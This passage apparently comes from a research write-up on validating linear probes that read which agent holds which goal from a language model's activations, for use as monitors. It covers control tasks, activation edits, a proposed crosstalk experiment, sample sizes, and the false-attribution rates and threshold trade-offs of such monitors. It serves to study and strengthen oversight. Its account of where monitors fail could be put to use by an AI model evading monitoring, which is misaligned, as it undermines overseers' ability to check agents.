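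Poor results on held-out entities are also ambiguous, since a linear probe can fail on new nouns even if every agent has the same role vector. Good results are more informative. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested frozen probes on new entities and obligations. In all six models, comparing the probe's output with the model's answer still detected errors better than the model's confidence did.

A random subspace shows how much a probe can read from any set of directions of the same size. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) projects activations onto 64 random features for this purpose, but warns against treating the result as a chance baseline because the projection keeps part of the original information.

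### Control tasks

A probe can score well by memorizing words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

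A linear probe for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model, was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

For agents and goals, the control would give Alice the same random goal in every text, whatever the text states. High accuracy on it would mean that the probe can memorize which goal goes with each name. Such memorization matters most when each agent has only a few goals in the training texts. If the texts pair agents and goals at random, it does not help the probe.

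Low selectivity can be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe learned a control task with 74.48 percent accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, although it had ranked as the most selective probe in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the activations. If a label depends only on the word, a probe can easily read it from any vector that identifies the word.

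High selectivity does not rule out a shortcut. If the first-named agent always does the deleting, random labels remove both the binding and the link between name order and deletion. A probe that relies on name order then fails on the control and appears selective.

A stricter control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for positions in a chain of reasoning, so that knowing the position was equally useful for the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes still did better on the real labels, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The equivalent control for agents' goals would shuffle the goals only among texts that name Alice in the same place.

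A classifier that sees only the text can reveal cues unrelated to binding. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses one that counts runs of three to five characters. In the sentences about Alice and Bob, no such run is long enough to include both a name and its goal, so this classifier would score exactly 50 percent on the swapped pair. If it scores much higher on a probe's usual test texts, those texts contain an unrelated cue.

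### Edits to the activations

Removing the direction that a probe uses for Bob's goal may not show whether his goal causes the errors, because the vector may hold the same information in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a vector (y, y), which stores a value twice. Deleting the first component disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe can read the value from the second.

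In small trained networks, Jiang found that removing one direction barely changed the accuracy of a refitted probe, which stayed at 1.000 in one case and went from 0.987 to 0.988 in another. In two pretrained models, removing directions repeatedly until no linear probe beat chance reduced task accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3 percent.

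Replacing Bob's goal avoids some of this difficulty. The researcher patches in the change that occurs when the text gives Bob a different goal, then uses a newly trained probe to check that his old goal is gone. If there is crosstalk, Alice's score for Bob's new goal should rise by about ρ times the increase in Bob's own score in a plain readout.

The edit needs to be estimated on different entities from those in the test. Li and Webb calculated their binding-ID vectors from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so their edits could not rely on memorized names. The edit also needs a matched control, such as a random direction of the same length. Dawlah and colleagues also used a direction fitted after shuffling the agent and patient labels, which retains quirks of the texts but no information about role.

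If the model's answer does not change, the edit may be in the wrong place. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed activations toward the correct obligation and repaired 94 percent of the errors in Pythia-1.4B but only 18 percent in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Even a perfect probe at that location could not have repaired most of DeepSeek-Coder's errors.

### An experiment to measure crosstalk

The following experiment would vary load and role similarity while keeping the vocabulary of each text almost constant.

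1. Every text names the same 16 agents and 16 goals, chosen from a pool of 32 goals. It links K agents to one goal each, with K set to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and mentions the remaining agents and goals without linking them. Pairings and order change at random.
2. The probe reads one vector that covers the whole list, such as the average of its tokens. Adding pairs to a text does not raise the load at each goal's own token, so readings there serve as a comparison. If swapped pairs at K = 2 score 50 percent on the average, it holds no readable binding and the experiment needs another vector.
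3. On separate texts, the researcher estimates ρ for each pair of agents by changing one goal at a time, then compares agents with low, medium and high similarity.
4. Two readers use the same vectors. The plain reader's weights are the average change in the vector when Alice gets a particular goal. The other reader is an ordinary trained probe.
5. Each wrong answer counts as a rival goal, a goal mentioned without an owner, or an absent goal.

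An agent's neighbours in the list are good candidates for high similarity. When Tang and colleagues edited an object's activation, the effect spread in a bell-shaped curve over objects nearby in the order.

The counts in step 5 need adjusting for the number of goals of each kind. At K = 8 there are seven rivals, eight unowned goals and 16 absent ones, so if errors were spread evenly across goals, about 23 percent would be rivals. Xu and colleagues similarly split vision-language models' answers. Another object in the group accounted for 75 percent of LLaVA-1.5's errors but only 29 percent of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, a difference that overall accuracy does not show.

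For comparison with theory, the accuracy formula has to allow some wrong goals to score higher than others. Kleyko, Rosato and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptron Theory for Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks*, give the version

p = ∫ N(x; μ₁, σ₁) ∏ⱼ Φ((x − μⱼ)/σⱼ) dx.

N is the normal density of the true goal's score, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Each wrong goal j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, and the product is taken over all wrong goals. Under crosstalk with a plain reader, μ₁ is 1, μⱼ is ρ for the goal of an agent with similarity ρ, and μⱼ is 0 for a goal no agent has. The standard deviations depend on K and the effective dimension.

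A test for crosstalk has to base its predictions on ρ, K and the effective dimension. If the means and spreads were measured from the probe's scores instead, the formula would predict the error rate well whatever had caused the errors. Trained probes also need a version of the formula that includes correlations between scores. Kleyko and colleagues found that the simpler formula overestimated the accuracy of a readout fitted by regression, while the version with correlations predicted it correctly.

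If the effective dimension is 128, a ±1 code gives these chances that a particular wrong goal outscores Alice's own in a plain readout:

| Pairs (K) | Goal of an agent with ρ = 0.5 | Absent goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.001% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 0.17% |
| 16 | 14.7% | 2.1% |

The rival rate depends heavily on the estimate of the effective dimension. For eight pairs, it would fall from 5.8 percent to 1.3 percent if the dimension were 256 instead of 128. The participation ratio is too low in small samples, but *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) provides a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias by averaging only over products of different inputs. The estimator can also remove noise if there are two noisy recordings of each input. A language model gives the same activations every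 time it processes a text, but two versions of each text with different irrelevant words could take the place of the two recordings.

Several outcomes would count against crosstalk:

- Errors are as common at K = 1 as at K = 8.
- Each rival goal is no more common as an answer than each unowned goal, even when the roles are similar.
- The plain reader's errors do not depend on ρ.
- Replacing Bob's goal in the vector does not affect Alice's scores.
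- Errors are far more common than the theoretical curve allows for any plausible effective dimension.

If rival errors disappear once the researcher excludes questions that the model answers wrongly, the model's confusion is the more likely cause, although crosstalk could be causing that confusion. If the plain reader makes many rival errors and the trained probe makes few, the roles overlap in the vector but the probe has learned to cancel the overlap.

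### The number of texts

Suppose the share of readings that name a rival goal rises from 2 to 5 percent between two conditions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² ≈ 585

independent readings. These would contain about 12 rival errors in one condition and 29 in the other. A 90 percent chance takes about 785 readings. With 200 readings per condition, the number of test texts in each of Ravulapalli and colleagues' main runs, the rate would have to rise from 2 to about 8 percent.

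Readings from the same text are not independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one benchmark, equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. If the researcher asks about all eight agents in each text and errors within a text have correlation r, the required number of readings grows by a factor of 1 + 7r. For r = 0.2 that factor is 2.4, so each condition needs about 1,400 readings, or 176 texts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors from 2.4 to 12.4 for 13 repetitions of each task, so the researcher needs to measure r in a pilot.

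Testing many combinations of K and ρ also raises the chance of a false finding. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides standard corrections. With 12 comparisons, the simplest correction divides the significance level by 12 and raises the number of independent readings required from 585 to about 1,025. Comparing the plain reader with the trained probe takes fewer texts, because both read the same vectors and the researcher can count the texts on which only one is wrong.

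### Small error rates and many pairings

A rise of a few percentage points is important when a monitor checks every agent against every goal. With K agents and K goals, one each, there are K² possible links, of which K are true and K(K − 1) are false. If the probe accepts 1 percent of the false links, the expected number of false attributions per text is:

| Agents and goals (K) | False links | Expected false attributions | False share of reported links |
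|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 0.56 | 7% |
| 32 | 992 | 9.9 | 24% |

The last column assumes that the probe finds every true link. If errors are independent, 43 percent of texts with eight agents contain at least one false attribution, and nearly all texts with 32 agents do.

To keep the chance of any false attribution in a text to 1 percent, the probe can accept at most about 0.018 percent of false links at K = 8 and 0.001 percent at K = 32. Confirming either figure with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 texts with no false attributions.

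### Remedies and their costs

Reading at entity tokens is the only one of the four common remedies that lowers the load itself. In Huang and colleagues' images, for example, probes recovered far more of the binding from the spatial tokens than from the summary token. But the monitor has to identify which tokens belong to which agent, which is itself a binding problem in a story with pronouns. A token may also hold an outdated pairing or a record of the previous character.

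If the token's vector still contains several pairs, one-to-one matching can help. The monitor considers only assignments in which no two agents share a goal and picks the one with the highest total score, rather than choosing each agent's goal separately. In the earlier ±1 example with eight pairs, 128 dimensions and a role similarity of 0.6, Bob's goal outscored Alice's in about 10 percent of plain readouts. If the monitor only has to decide which of the two wants to delete and which wants to keep, comparing the two possible assignments gives the wrong answer about 0.6 percent of the time. The leak and much of the noise affect both agents' scores alike, so they partly cancel.

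One-to-one matching causes errors when two people share a goal. If Alice and Bob both want to delete the records, matching has to give one of them a different goal. One wrong link also forces at least one other wrong link. The method suits lists in which everyone has a different task, but it is a poor choice for detecting agents that share a harmful plan.

A monitor that allows shared or missing goals needs a threshold. Frady and colleagues distinguish classification, where the reader only identifies a symbol, from detection, where it also decides whether a symbol is present. Noise grows with load, so a threshold that works for eight agents may fail for 32. In a random code with 512 effective dimensions, a threshold at half the true score gives about 0.002 false attributions per text at K = 8 and 23 at K = 32. Raising the threshold to 93 percent of the true score at K = 32 reduces false attributions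 to 0.1 per text, but the monitor then misses 39 percent of the true links. A higher threshold is also an inefficient way to deal with similar roles, because their leak does not average out.

Training on swapped pairs mainly discourages shortcuts, because it penalizes a probe for relying on which words are present. If the pairs cover varied goals, it can also teach the probe to cancel the signal from a similar role, though this adds some noise. The researcher also has to add texts in which agents share a goal. Even then, the probe may work only for familiar names, as happened at the end of the sentences Dawlah and colleagues used.
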